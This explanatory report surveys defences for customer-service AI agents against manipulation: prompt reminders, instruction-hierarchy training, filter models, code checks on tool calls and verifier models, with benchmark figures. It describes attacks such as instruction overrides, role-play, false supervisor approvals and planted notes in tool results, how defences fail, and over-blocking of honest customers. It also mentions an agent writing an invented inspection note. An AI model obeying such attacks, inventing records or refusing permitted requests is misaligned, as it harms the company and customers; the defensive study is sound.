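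To prevent over-blocking, the researchers also included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and penalised the model for refusing them. Without these requests, the model resisted attacks slightly better, at 95.7% compared with 94.1%. But its score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in a separate set of safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. This is the clearest evidence here that a defence can look better against attackers because it refuses more honest users.

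Prompt fixes added little once the model had this training. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of ability elsewhere. On the trained model, the defences tested, which included prompt fixes and second models, brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of ability, and some reduced both. A reminder that helped an old model may therefore be worth removing after an upgrade.

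Models from other developers may not have the same training. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed a policy placed first over a conflicting later instruction 63% and 76% of the time. Qwen 3.5 models did so 12% to 42% of the time. The families also differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason to retest a prompt after switching models.

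More recent work tries to separate instructions from data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models to treat a lower-ranked instruction as material for the higher-ranked task when the two instructions set different tasks. For example, a model told to translate a message should translate a command inside it rather than obey it. This training suits a translator better than a customer-service agent, which has to act on many of the customer's requests.

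None of this training deals with a believable lie. The ranking applies only to instructions, and a false claim of insurance isn't one, so the agent still has to check the record.

### When a prompt fix is worth having

Prompt fixes still make sense for most companies because a few extra sentences add almost nothing to the price of a conversation. Repeating a long policy before every reply costs more, since the model has to read it each time, and selecting the relevant clauses takes an extra model call. A company can still try any of these before building anything else. If an attack is spreading, a new line in the prompt may stop some copies of it while engineers write a proper check.

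Prompt fixes are also most useful against the customers a company is likely to see most often. Many people who ask for something forbidden don't know the rules or are trying their luck. In Nakash and colleagues' tests, repeating the relevant clauses cut the success rate of plain requests by about a third, from 50.2% to 34.0%. Over four tries, the reminder cut the share of cases in which plain requests worked at least once from 69% to 51%, while CRAFT's rate fell only from 85% to 76%.

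Clear instructions may be enough for an agent that only answers questions, if the company can tolerate an occasional embarrassing reply or mistaken promise. An agent that can issue refunds needs more than instructions. AgentPolicyForge tested favourable conditions, with a recent model and an attacker who asked only once, and about one forbidden request in seven still went through.

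## Filter models that read the messages

A company whose prompt doesn't stop enough attacks can add a *guard model*, which is any second model that protects the first. The simplest kind is a *filter model*, which reads messages and scores them as acceptable or not. A filter is easy to install because it doesn't need access to the company's records, but without them it usually can't tell a forbidden refund from a permitted one.

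### From message to verdict

An *input filter* reads the customer's message before the agent answers it, and an *output filter* reads the agent's reply before the customer gets it. Either can read only that message or the whole conversation so far.

Many filters are themselves small language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. The model takes a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the agent, the conversation, and the required answer format. It then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories involved.

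A message's score is the probability that the filter's first output token is "unsafe". Software flags the message if the score reaches a set *threshold*. *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same method for a later version of the filter.

A filter model's flag has no effect until other software acts on it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) treats the flag as a triage signal and leaves the surrounding application to block the message, refuse the request or rewrite the answer. A company could also hand the conversation to a member of staff.

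Output filters have to work quickly because many chatbots display a reply while still writing it. Anthropic's output filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), updates its score after every token and cuts the reply off once the score passes the threshold. One filter tested in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags a reply if any token scores at least 0.91 or three in a row score at least 0.86. During Anthropic's tests, a bug delayed the cut-off, letting people receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply.

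### Choosing a threshold

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of forbidden messages that the filter flags. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of allowed messages that it flags by mistake. If $s(x)$ is the score of message $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

$$\text{TPR}(\tau)=P(s(x)\ge\tau \mid x \text{ forbidden}),\qquad \text{FPR}(\tau)=P(s(x)\ge\tau \mid x \text{ allowed}).$$

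Raising the threshold can only lower both rates or leave them unchanged. Suppose 1,000 customers each send one message, and ten of them are attackers. A filter might give these invented results:

| Threshold | Attackers flagged | Honest customers flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 40% | 0.5% |

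Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 catches five more attackers but also stops 94 more honest customers. Even at 0.95, five of the nine people flagged are honest, because attackers are rare.

Real filters show the same trade-off. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that the filter Qwen3Guard-4B caught 94.6% of harmful requests on its strict setting and 78.3% on its loose one. But the loose setting was right more often overall (91.3% of the time, compared with 85.7%) because it flagged fewer harmless requests.

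An honest customer's chance of being wrongly flagged grows with each message, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages, an honest customer who sends ten has a 9.6% chance of being stopped at least once. The chance is lower if the mistakes cluster on certain customers and topics.

Published false-positive rates depend heavily on the messages tested. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on its harmless prompts. Oblakov and colleagues measured 7% for the same model on harmless Russian requests, and 24% after altering the requests, for example by swapping characters. They had paired harmless requests with harmful ones on the same subject, such as pharmacology and drugs. To know its own rate, a company therefore has to measure it on its customers' messages.

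A filter can make fewer errors when it reads the model's reply as well as the user's request. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail on several finance policies. Under one policy, the filter caught 47.0% of violating requests and wrongly flagged 9.4% of acceptable ones. When it also received the model's reply, it caught 48.4% and wrongly flagged 4.2%.

### Four kinds of filter

*Harm classifiers* look for a fixed list of dangerous or offensive content. The original Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and planning other crimes. Plain swearing isn't on the list, so Llama Guard might not have stopped DPD's rude chatbot. Later versions have 14 categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code-running tools, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*.

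Newer harm classifiers are considerably better at this job. Researchers often compare them by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flags that are correct) with *recall* (another name for the true-positive rate):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

In tests of harmful replies, *RealGuard* reports F1 scores of 64.4% for Llama Guard 4 and 81.3% for the largest Qwen3Guard model in its strict setting.

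*Injection detectors* look for attempts to override the agent's instructions. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 labels text as benign or malicious, whatever its subject. In Meta's examples, a greeting scores 0.001 and a command to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one. An attack spread over a long conversation may then look harmless in every segment. Oblakov and colleagues ran 15 filters on the same 4,417 English injection attempts, and the filters caught between 66% and 90% of them. The test included no harmless messages, so it doesn't show how many honest customers the filters would block.

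*Topic filters* restrict a chatbot to subjects related to its company's business. Such a filter could have stopped the Chevrolet and Chipotle chatbots from writing code, but it would not block a customer's request for an airline refund, because that is on topic.

A company can also build an *output filter for commercial terms*, which checks the agent's replies for prices, discounts or promises. The simplest version searches for currency signs and percentages, while a better one uses a language model to check whether the reply commits the company to anything.

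The airline customer from the first section has a non-refundable basic economy ticket and no insurance, and wants a refund because their plans changed. The table shows what each filter would probably do if this customer attacked the agent, and if an insured customer who really was ill asked for the same refund. These are inferences from how the filters work, not test results.

| Filter | Customer tells the agent it now has looser rules | Customer falsely claims insurance and illness | Insured, ill customer asks honestly |
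|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Injection detector | Probably flags | Passes | Passes |
| Topic filter | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Output filter for refunds | Flags any reply granting the refund | Flags any reply granting the refund | Flags any reply granting the refund |

Only the output filter reacts to the lie, and it reacts the same way to the honest customer. It may also react too late, because the agent normally calls the cancellation tool before it replies to the customer, so the refund is already under way when the filter reads the reply.

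The output filter is more useful for an agent without tools, where the harm comes from what the agent promises. If staff had to approve every discount, the filter could have held back the offer of a one-dollar Tahoe and the British shop's 80% discount code. It would have more trouble with the discount of about 7% that Fraser negotiated on a Trax, because a dealership's chatbot routinely quotes prices. To catch that discount, the filter would need the price list and the dealer's limits on bargaining.

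### A harmless request can break the policy

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Air Canada case to point out that refunds fall well outside the harm categories that filters like Llama Guard check for. A polite request to cancel a ticket contains no violence, hate or crime, so a harm classifier that lets it through is working correctly.

Hoover and colleagues tested filter models on 543 conversations, each paired with a written policy. Their wider collection of rules includes a ban on discounts and a 60-day limit on returns. They added a category for policy violations to Llama Guard 3 and defined it, but the filter's F1 was only 13.1%, compared with an average of 72.1% on six tests of ordinary harms. WildGuard, another harm classifier, scored 20.9% on the policy conversations and averaged 80.0% on the harm tests.

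The team trained its own filter, DynaGuard, on thousands of invented policies, and it scored 73.1% on the same conversations. Harm classifiers' poor scores are therefore partly due to their training, and better training can raise them.

A filter can't check a rule when the facts it needs are missing from the text it reads. It can apply a 60-day limit only if the order date appears there, and a date that the customer typed may be false. Shang and colleagues add that a request to break a rule doesn't prove a violation, because the agent may propose a different action.

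The limit can be put in terms of the two rates. Suppose dishonest customers write exactly what honest ones write, and only their bookings differ. A filter that reads only their messages gives both groups the same scores, so

$$\text{TPR}(\tau)=\text{FPR}(\tau)\quad\text{for every threshold } \tau.$$

If such a filter stops 80% of the liars, it also stops 80% of the honest customers. Real liars may word their messages differently from honest customers, which would let a filter do somewhat better. But to separate the two groups reliably, a company needs a verifier that checks the account and the proposed action.

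### Filters that read the company's own rules

Some newer filters take a written policy as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that applies whatever policy the developer supplies, whereas a traditional classifier needs retraining when the policy changes. An airline could edit its fare rules and have the filter apply them the same day. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still perform better, and that the filter can be slow and expensive to run.

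These filters have particular trouble enforcing rules against things that are normally fine, such as refunding certain tickets. *SingGuard* (2026) tested models on normally harmless content that the supplied policy forbids. Accuracy ranged from 38% for a general-purpose model to 57% for the best version of the purpose-built filter. The same models were right about 89% to 95% of the time when the content was harmless and the policy allowed it.

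Exceptions make the task harder still. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 1,000 conversations averaging about 13 turns and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 35.3% when the policies included exceptions and conditions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fell from 38.6% to 2.0%.

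A typical mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, while missing context that ruled it out. The airline's cancellation rules are largely exceptions, and a customer who mentions insurance and illness supplies such a phrase.

The scoring in this test is harsh. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a model failed if it found only five, although a company would need only one violation to justify a block. The policies also covered subjects such as privacy and fraud rather than airline fares.

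The way the filter receives the policy also makes a large difference to its accuracy. When gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time and was given the related exceptions with each rule, it got the whole list right in 42.3% of the conversations with exceptions. A company could organise its rules this way, but the filter would need many more model calls.

### The strongest result for filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, provide the best evidence that filters can withstand determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop a model from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution" listing forbidden and permitted kinds of content, and used language models to turn it into training examples. They translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreaks, and used the results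 to train an input filter and an output filter.

They invited 405 people to attack the first version, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. Together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying role-play, the DAN persona, gradual escalation and other methods.

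None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. No report matched that model's detail on more than five questions, and the most successful person matched it on six across all their reports.

This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built improved filters for chemical weapons content. They added many more examples of permitted content and chose the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. The new system blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters, and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

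People attacked the filters that refused 44% of traffic, but the filters with few wrong refusals had only automated tests. The study therefore doesn't show that such a filter would withstand thousands of hours of human attacks.

Filters are much better suited to weapons instructions than to refunds, because the instructions are dangerous no matter who asks for them. The category also changes slowly, so developers have time to collect borderline examples, such as school chemistry, while an airline's refund rules can change with every sale.

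Success also means something different in customer service, where a customer who wants a refund needs to get past the filter only once. Someone making a weapon needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a filter that blocks most of them does a lot of good. Attackers in Anthropic's study did get some forbidden information, but Anthropic still counted the defence as successful because nobody got all of it.

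### Role-play over many messages

Role-play attacks often unfold gradually, which makes them hard to catch with a filter that reads one message at a time. In *SafeDream* (2026), filters that judged each turn separately flagged attacks only after harmful content had appeared. These filters saw no earlier messages, so the result is weak evidence about filters that read the whole conversation.

Some filter models are good at telling risky conversations from safe ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how often a filter gives a randomly chosen risky conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On conversations written by people, a small Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and a small Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. The choice of filter therefore matters a lot, but a company would still have to pick a threshold and check how many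 honest customers the filter stops.

A filter that scores well on a fixed set of conversations may still fail against an attacker who adapts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even filters that judge whole sessions remain substantially vulnerable to attacks over several turns. Adaptive attackers have defeated most of the published defences they have targeted, including filters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of these defences, most with success rates above 90%.

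Developers can retrain a filter as new attacks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a filter sold by the security company Sangfor. Role-play framing was one of three new jailbreak techniques the system had to learn. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples. Half of these are harmless, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat every role-play as an attack. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

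Retraining starts only after a person or software notices a failure. Sangfor's staff learn of new techniques from customer feedback, their own tests, research papers and security forums, and software looks for unusual clusters of messages in live traffic. None of these is likely to pick out a polite customer with a false insurance claim. The airline would probably have to find the improper refund in its own accounts first.

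## Rules enforced in code outside the model

A filter can miss a forbidden refund because the customer's messages look ordinary. To avoid relying on the messages, a company can enforce its rules in the software that executes the agent's tool calls. A customer may still persuade the model to request a refund, but the software looks up the booking and rejects the call if the fare doesn't allow one. A different story in a new chat gets the same result, because the check doesn't use the story.

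The TACT-Bench agent that issued store credit for a speaker assumed the software would reject an unapproved credit. The software would have done so if its code had required approval.

The airline in *τ-bench* could protect its cancellation tool this way. A few lines of code could check the reservation record against the fare rules and block cancellation of the uninsured basic economy ticket from the first section. The code couldn't detect when an insured customer lies about being ill.

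### Caps, codes, logins and approvals

The simplest rule is a cap. If a dealership's ordering tool rejects any discount above 10%, no conversation can produce a valid order for a one-dollar Tahoe. But a cap on each transaction doesn't limit the total, and a customer who can't get $200 in one refund may ask for four refunds of $50. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of checking one step at a time, since every step can pass while the sequence breaks the policy. To prevent this, the software has to keep a running total for each customer.

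A shop can also let only its own system create discount codes. This is why the code that the British shop's chatbot made up failed at the checkout. If the agent has a tool that creates real codes, that tool needs its own cap.

A login check ties each tool call to the signed-in customer, so the refund tool accepts only that customer's orders. The customer's identity has to come from the login system, because the model may pass on whatever the customer typed. Meta blamed the Instagram thefts on the lack of such a check. A login check doesn't stop customers from lying about their own orders.

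For large amounts, the software can hold a tool call until a staff member approves it. The approval should cover only that exact call, or the agent could get a refund approved and then change the amount or destination. The reviewer also needs reliable information. A manager who read the TACT-Bench agent's invented note about a technician inspecting a sofa might well have approved the replacement.

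### Turning a policy document into checks

A programmer can write a few caps by hand, but an airline policy contains dozens of conditions and changes from time to time. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that uses language models to write the checks in advance. Its input is the policy document, a description of each tool and the format of the company's data.

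ToolGuard first has a model split the policy into separate rules and link each one to the tools it governs. The 24-hour rule, the insurance rule and the rule requiring explicit confirmation all apply to the cancellation tool. The model also writes examples of requests that follow or break each rule. ToolGuard turns these examples into software tests, has a model write Python code to enforce the rules, and revises the code until it passes the tests or the allowed attempts run out. A specialist can review the list of rules and the finished code.

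The code that checks a tool's rules runs just before each call to the tool and can look up records itself. If a call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and has to change its plan.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, running each task ten times. The agent handled 68.5% of the conversations correctly with ToolGuard, up from 45.0% without it. The number of tasks it got right in all ten runs rose from five to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before every action raised that number only from five to six, which fits the weak results for reminders in other tests.

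No customer in these tasks made an allowed request, so the results don't show how many honest customers the checks would turn away. In later tests by Kang and colleagues, turning away honest customers was a serious problem with some agents.

Mistakes can enter at both stages of the translation. The model with the best overall mapping found 77% of the relevant policy passages on average, and the passages it missed never reached the code. Adding irrelevant rules to the document made the model less accurate. Code from the best code-writing model passed an average of 82% of the researchers' hand-written tests when people had done the mapping, and 75% when a model had. The automatically generated tests can't reveal a misread rule, because they are based on the same misreading.

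Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a person still needs to read the generated code. ToolGuard is now a component of Langflow, a program for building agents, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*. In an example Langflow published, a person reviews the code generated for a clinic's discount policy before switching it on.

### When the code enforces the wrong rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Nomos*, measured how often a model makes errors when translating a policy into rules. Their system takes the policy, the tool descriptions and a fixed list of conditions that the software can test, such as whether a fare is basic economy. People prepare that list once for each type of business. A fairly small language model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools the clause should restrict. The model does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear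 in most runs. Ordinary code also checks whether each rule can work.

Many of the proposed rules could not have worked. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no customer could have been helped. The checks found faults like this in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

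Code can also reliably enforce the opposite of what the company wrote. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the system produced a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. A company with chat logs could test its own rules the same way.

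When the agent proposes a call, Nomos checks it using only facts from tool results and the customer's messages. It ignores the agent's own statements, so an approval the agent wrongly assumes can't get a call through. The check takes microseconds and needs no language model. But because Nomos accepts what the customer says, a lie may still work when no record contradicts it.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect by checking the agents' calls against a separate set of hand-written rules. In airline tasks, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's state-changing calls broke one of these rules, compared with 2.6% of the calls that Nomos let through. In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

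The high unguarded rates depend partly on how violations are counted. Agents often made several changes after the customer had said yes once, and the researchers counted each extra change as a violation. If one yes can cover all the changes the agent has announced, the unguarded rates are lower, but guarding still cuts them from 36.8% to 2.6% and from 13.6% to 5.3%.

The guarded airline agent made about a third as many changes, but it completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%. That gain could be due to chance, but the agent also succeeded more consistently over two to four attempts, and that improvement was statistically significant. Retail results barely changed.

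Some of the remaining errors would matter a lot to a company facing fraud. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 broke two clauses that the system had never turned into rules. One of those clauses limits where a refund can go. TACT-Bench's agents usually failed when a customer tried to redirect a refund, so an attacker would probably find this gap.

Another rule was too broad. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers pay to change cabins, and Nomos blocked both. Blocking cabin changes would also stop customers from upgrading in order to cancel, the loophole described in the first section, but only by refusing an upgrade the policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it.

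### What a formal proof guarantees

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. A model drafted rules from the parts of *τ²-bench*'s retail, airline and telecom policies that software could enforce, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. The final set had 45 rules covering 43 tools.

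Before each call, LeanGuard takes a fresh copy of the relevant records and combines it with a log of earlier events. If $c$ stands for the proposed call together with this information, the call runs only when

$$\Big(\bigvee_{p} p(c)\Big)\;\land\;\Big(\bigwedge_{r} r(c)\Big)\;\land\;\Big(\bigwedge_{f}\neg f(c)\Big)\;\land\;\text{no check on } c \text{ produced an error}.$$

The code allows an action only if at least one permit authorises that type of action, every requirement holds (for example, that the order belongs to the customer who has signed in), and no prohibition applies. The last condition means that a missing or damaged record leads to a refusal.

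Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies its rules correctly to every possible history of events. They did not prove that the rules match the company's policy, so the program would reliably enforce a badly translated rule. The proof also assumes that the records are accurate and that every important call passes through the check. *VeriGuard* (2025) likewise verifies its code in advance, but a language model fills in the code's inputs during the conversation, so correct code may still receive the wrong facts.

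Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. They executed at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations, and none with it. LeanGuard is designed to run only the calls that its rules allow, so its effect on task completion is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it explained each refusal, a difference small enough to be chance. When it refused without explanation, they completed 68.9%. Retail agents' completion rate fell more than average, by about eight percentage points even with explanations.

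The true number of forbidden calls was probably higher than 33, because the researchers couldn't check whether customers had consented in the unguarded conversations. Missing confirmation was the most common reason for a refusal in Nomos, so the lack of this check may explain much of the gap between these 33 calls and the 234 violations Yu and colleagues counted in airline tasks alone.

Sankar and colleagues also tried deliberate attacks from another benchmark, DTap. In its customer-service tasks, the success rate of attacks made directly by the user fell from 72.4% to 7.2%. But the researchers had only let the guarded agents read records, so the agents couldn't issue any refunds, fraudulent or legitimate, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 71.1% to 29.0%. The telecom results are more encouraging for companies whose agents mostly answer questions. Attack success fell from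 55.1% to 2.4%, with no loss on legitimate tasks, because few of those tasks required changing a record.

### A booking with and without consent

Many company rules depend on what people said during the conversation or on the result of an earlier tool call, so a check that reads only the details of the proposed call can't enforce them. Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 were of this kind.

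That figure understates what code can do. According to the researchers' labels, ten of the 29 depend only on an earlier tool result, such as the fare type, which code with access to the records can look up. The other 19 depend at least partly on the dialogue, for example on whether the customer agreed to a charge or asked for compensation.

Kang and colleagues also prove that a check must make mistakes if it ignores history that matters. Let $A$ be the proposed call and $H$ everything that happened before it. Let $Y$ be 1 if the call follows the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(H,A)$ be the probability that $Y=1$ given both the history and the call. A check that reads only the call gives it a score $g(A)$ between 0 and 1. If the error is the squared difference between $Y$ and the score, the expected error is

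$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2 \mid H,A\big]=p(H,A)\,\big(1-p(H,A)\big)+\big(p(H,A)-g(A)\big)^2.$$

The first term is uncertainty that remains even for a check that reads the whole history. The second term is the extra error from the score. Since $g(A)$ can't change with the history, its best value is the average of $p(H,A)$ over all the histories that lead to the same call. The extra error is then

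$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big],$$

which is zero only if the history never affects whether a given call is allowed.

Suppose an agent proposes to book a particular flight and charge it to the customer's saved card. In one version of the conversation, the customer has seen the price and said yes, so $p=1$. In the other, the customer has only asked what the flight would cost, so $p=0$. The call is identical in both. If the two versions are equally common, the best score is 0.5 and the extra error is

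$$\tfrac12(1-0.5)^2+\tfrac12(0-0.5)^2=0.25.$$

The software has to run or refuse each charge, but its input doesn't show whether the customer agreed to it. It can therefore charge a customer who never agreed or turn away one who did. More computing power can't prevent these errors, but a check that read the conversation correctly would.

The proof applies equally to a language model that reads only the call, so it isn't an argument against code in particular. Code can enforce consent if something else records it. In LeanGuard's design, the customer sees the exact action on a confirmation screen that the agent doesn't control. The approval is valid once, and only for that action. The experiments used a language model in place of a real screen, and it sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly, which a real button would avoid.

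It is unclear whether ToolGuard's checks can use the chat history. Zwerdling and colleagues list it among the inputs, and *PolicyGuide*, by Kang and colleagues, also says ToolGuard can use it. But Kang and colleagues report in an earlier paper that the checks receive no chat history. The code they tested may differ from the published design.

Recording a customer's consent when they press a button protects honest customers from unwanted charges, but a customer seeking an undeserved refund will press it too. To stop that customer, the company has to check the reason they give for the refund.

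### What checks on tool calls leave out

These checks can only block actions, so they can't make an agent act when it should. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGuard doesn't catch an agent that refuses a cancellation the policy allows.

Software that checks only state-changing calls can also miss mistakes made earlier in the conversation. *PolicyGuide* gives the example of telecom troubleshooting, where an agent has to diagnose a fault, give instructions and verify the result, sometimes without changing any company record. By its count, 54.0% of telecom requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with 4.7% of airline requirements.

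Checks on tool calls don't cover verbal commitments. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks still succeeded against agents protected by LeanGuard, and none of them involved a state-changing call. The harm was in what the agents wrote, which in customer service was mostly false statements about policy and abusive language. Among customer-service and travel attacks scored only on the agent's reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2% with LeanGuard.

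If the model promises a refund and the software then blocks it, the customer has the promise in writing and may dispute the refusal. The company can reduce this risk by having its software write the refund confirmation and send it only after the refund goes through. The model could still promise a refund in its own words, so the company would also need to check the model's replies.

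## A second model that checks each action

A *verifier* is a second language model that judges each state-changing call before the software runs it. Code can look up a fare type, but it can't tell whether a customer agreed to a charge unless the answer has been recorded. A verifier can find out by reading the conversation. In tests, verifiers stopped many of the forbidden actions that agents proposed, but they also stopped some honest customers, and skilled attackers still got past them.

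### From proposed call to verdict

Kang and colleagues published PolicyGuard, a verifier for customer-service agents, in June 2026. Suppose the customer with the non-refundable ticket falsely claims to have insurance, and the agent proposes to cancel the trip. The software holds the cancellation and sends the verifier the proposed action, the full written policy, a checklist for the cancellation tool, and the conversation so far, including earlier tool results.

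The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is wrong and what to do next. In this case, it might point out that the reservation shows no insurance. The cancellation tool then doesn't run, and the agent reads the advice before writing its next message. Read-only calls skip the verifier.

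A language model writes the checklists from the policy in advance, and a model then reviews them in another pass. The booking checklist covers whether the agent offered travel insurance and got an answer, and whether the customer said yes after seeing all the details. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that they included 34 of its 43 requirements exactly and eight partially. The checklists left out the ban on changing cabins once the customer has flown part of the trip, and they listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers.

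Because of errors like these, the verifier also gets the policy, with an instruction to treat it as the authority. When the researchers removed the policy and made every unmet item force a block, GPT 5.4's verifier blocked 60.1% of state-changing calls, up from 44.1%.

### Airline results

Kang and colleagues tested three agents on the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, running each task four times. Each agent's model also served as its verifier, so a stronger verifier couldn't make up for a weaker agent. They compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which uses code to check tool calls. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent handled correctly in all four runs.

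| Agent | Guard | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks requiring a refusal | 26 tasks requiring a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 46% | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 52% | 87.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 58% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72% | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 58% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 78% | 100% | 57.7% |
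| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48% | 75.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 44% | 79.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 60% | 100% | 23.1% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse overall because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed 13 of the 26 required changes without a guard and only 5 with ToolGuard. ToolGuard's code blocked 71% to 79% of the state-changing calls it checked. It returned the same error message each time, and agents often retried blindly.

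PolicyGuard blocked fewer calls, between 37% and 58%, and its advice helped agents recover. Still, most of the calls it blocked were in tasks where the customer was entitled to a change. With GPT 5.4, these tasks accounted for 95 of the 109 blocked calls. Many of these blocks may have been correct, since an agent that has skipped a confirmation should go back and get it.

Some of the blocks were plainly wrong. One customer told the Gemini agent that they confirmed the changes and the payment, and asked it to go ahead. The verifier blocked the call because the reply wasn't simply "yes". Gemini completed this task in all four runs without a guard, but only once with PolicyGuard.

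The overall improvement came from refusal tasks. Across the three agents, PolicyGuard made 13 more of these tasks reliable, and none stopped being reliable. Among tasks requiring a change, seven became reliable and five stopped being reliable, a difference that could easily be chance. For Gemini, the verifier mainly improved consistency. The share of tasks it got right every time rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of single runs that succeeded went from 70.0% to 69.5%.

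The airline version is also where PolicyGuard helped most. With GPT 5.4, it made only one more of the 114 retail tasks reliable, and one more of the 114 telecom tasks.

### Checking one's own work

When Kang and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 as the agent, telling it to check its own actions helped less than adding a separate verifier. Before each state-changing call, the agent had to review the action using the same policy and checklist that the verifier received. It reliably solved 50% of the airline tasks with this review, compared with 46% without it and 58% with a separate verifier.

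Both roles used the same model, so the separate verifier's advantage can't come from greater ability. An agent that has just decided to give a refund may tend to defend that decision, while a fresh copy has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also covers only one model and one way of asking for a self-check, and the gap between 50% and 58% is only four tasks.

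### False approvals and false checks

Kang and colleagues then added scripted deceptions to the 24 refusal tasks. In one, the simulated customer claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request by phone. In another, the customer claimed to have completed the identity checks earlier in the conversation. In a third, the tool results contained a planted note saying that the request was pre-approved. The table shows how many of the 24 tasks GPT 5.4 handled correctly in all four runs.

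| Deception | No guard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 |
| False supervisor approval | 18 | 21 |
| False claim of completed identity checks | 17 | 23 |
| Planted note in tool results | 16 | 22 |

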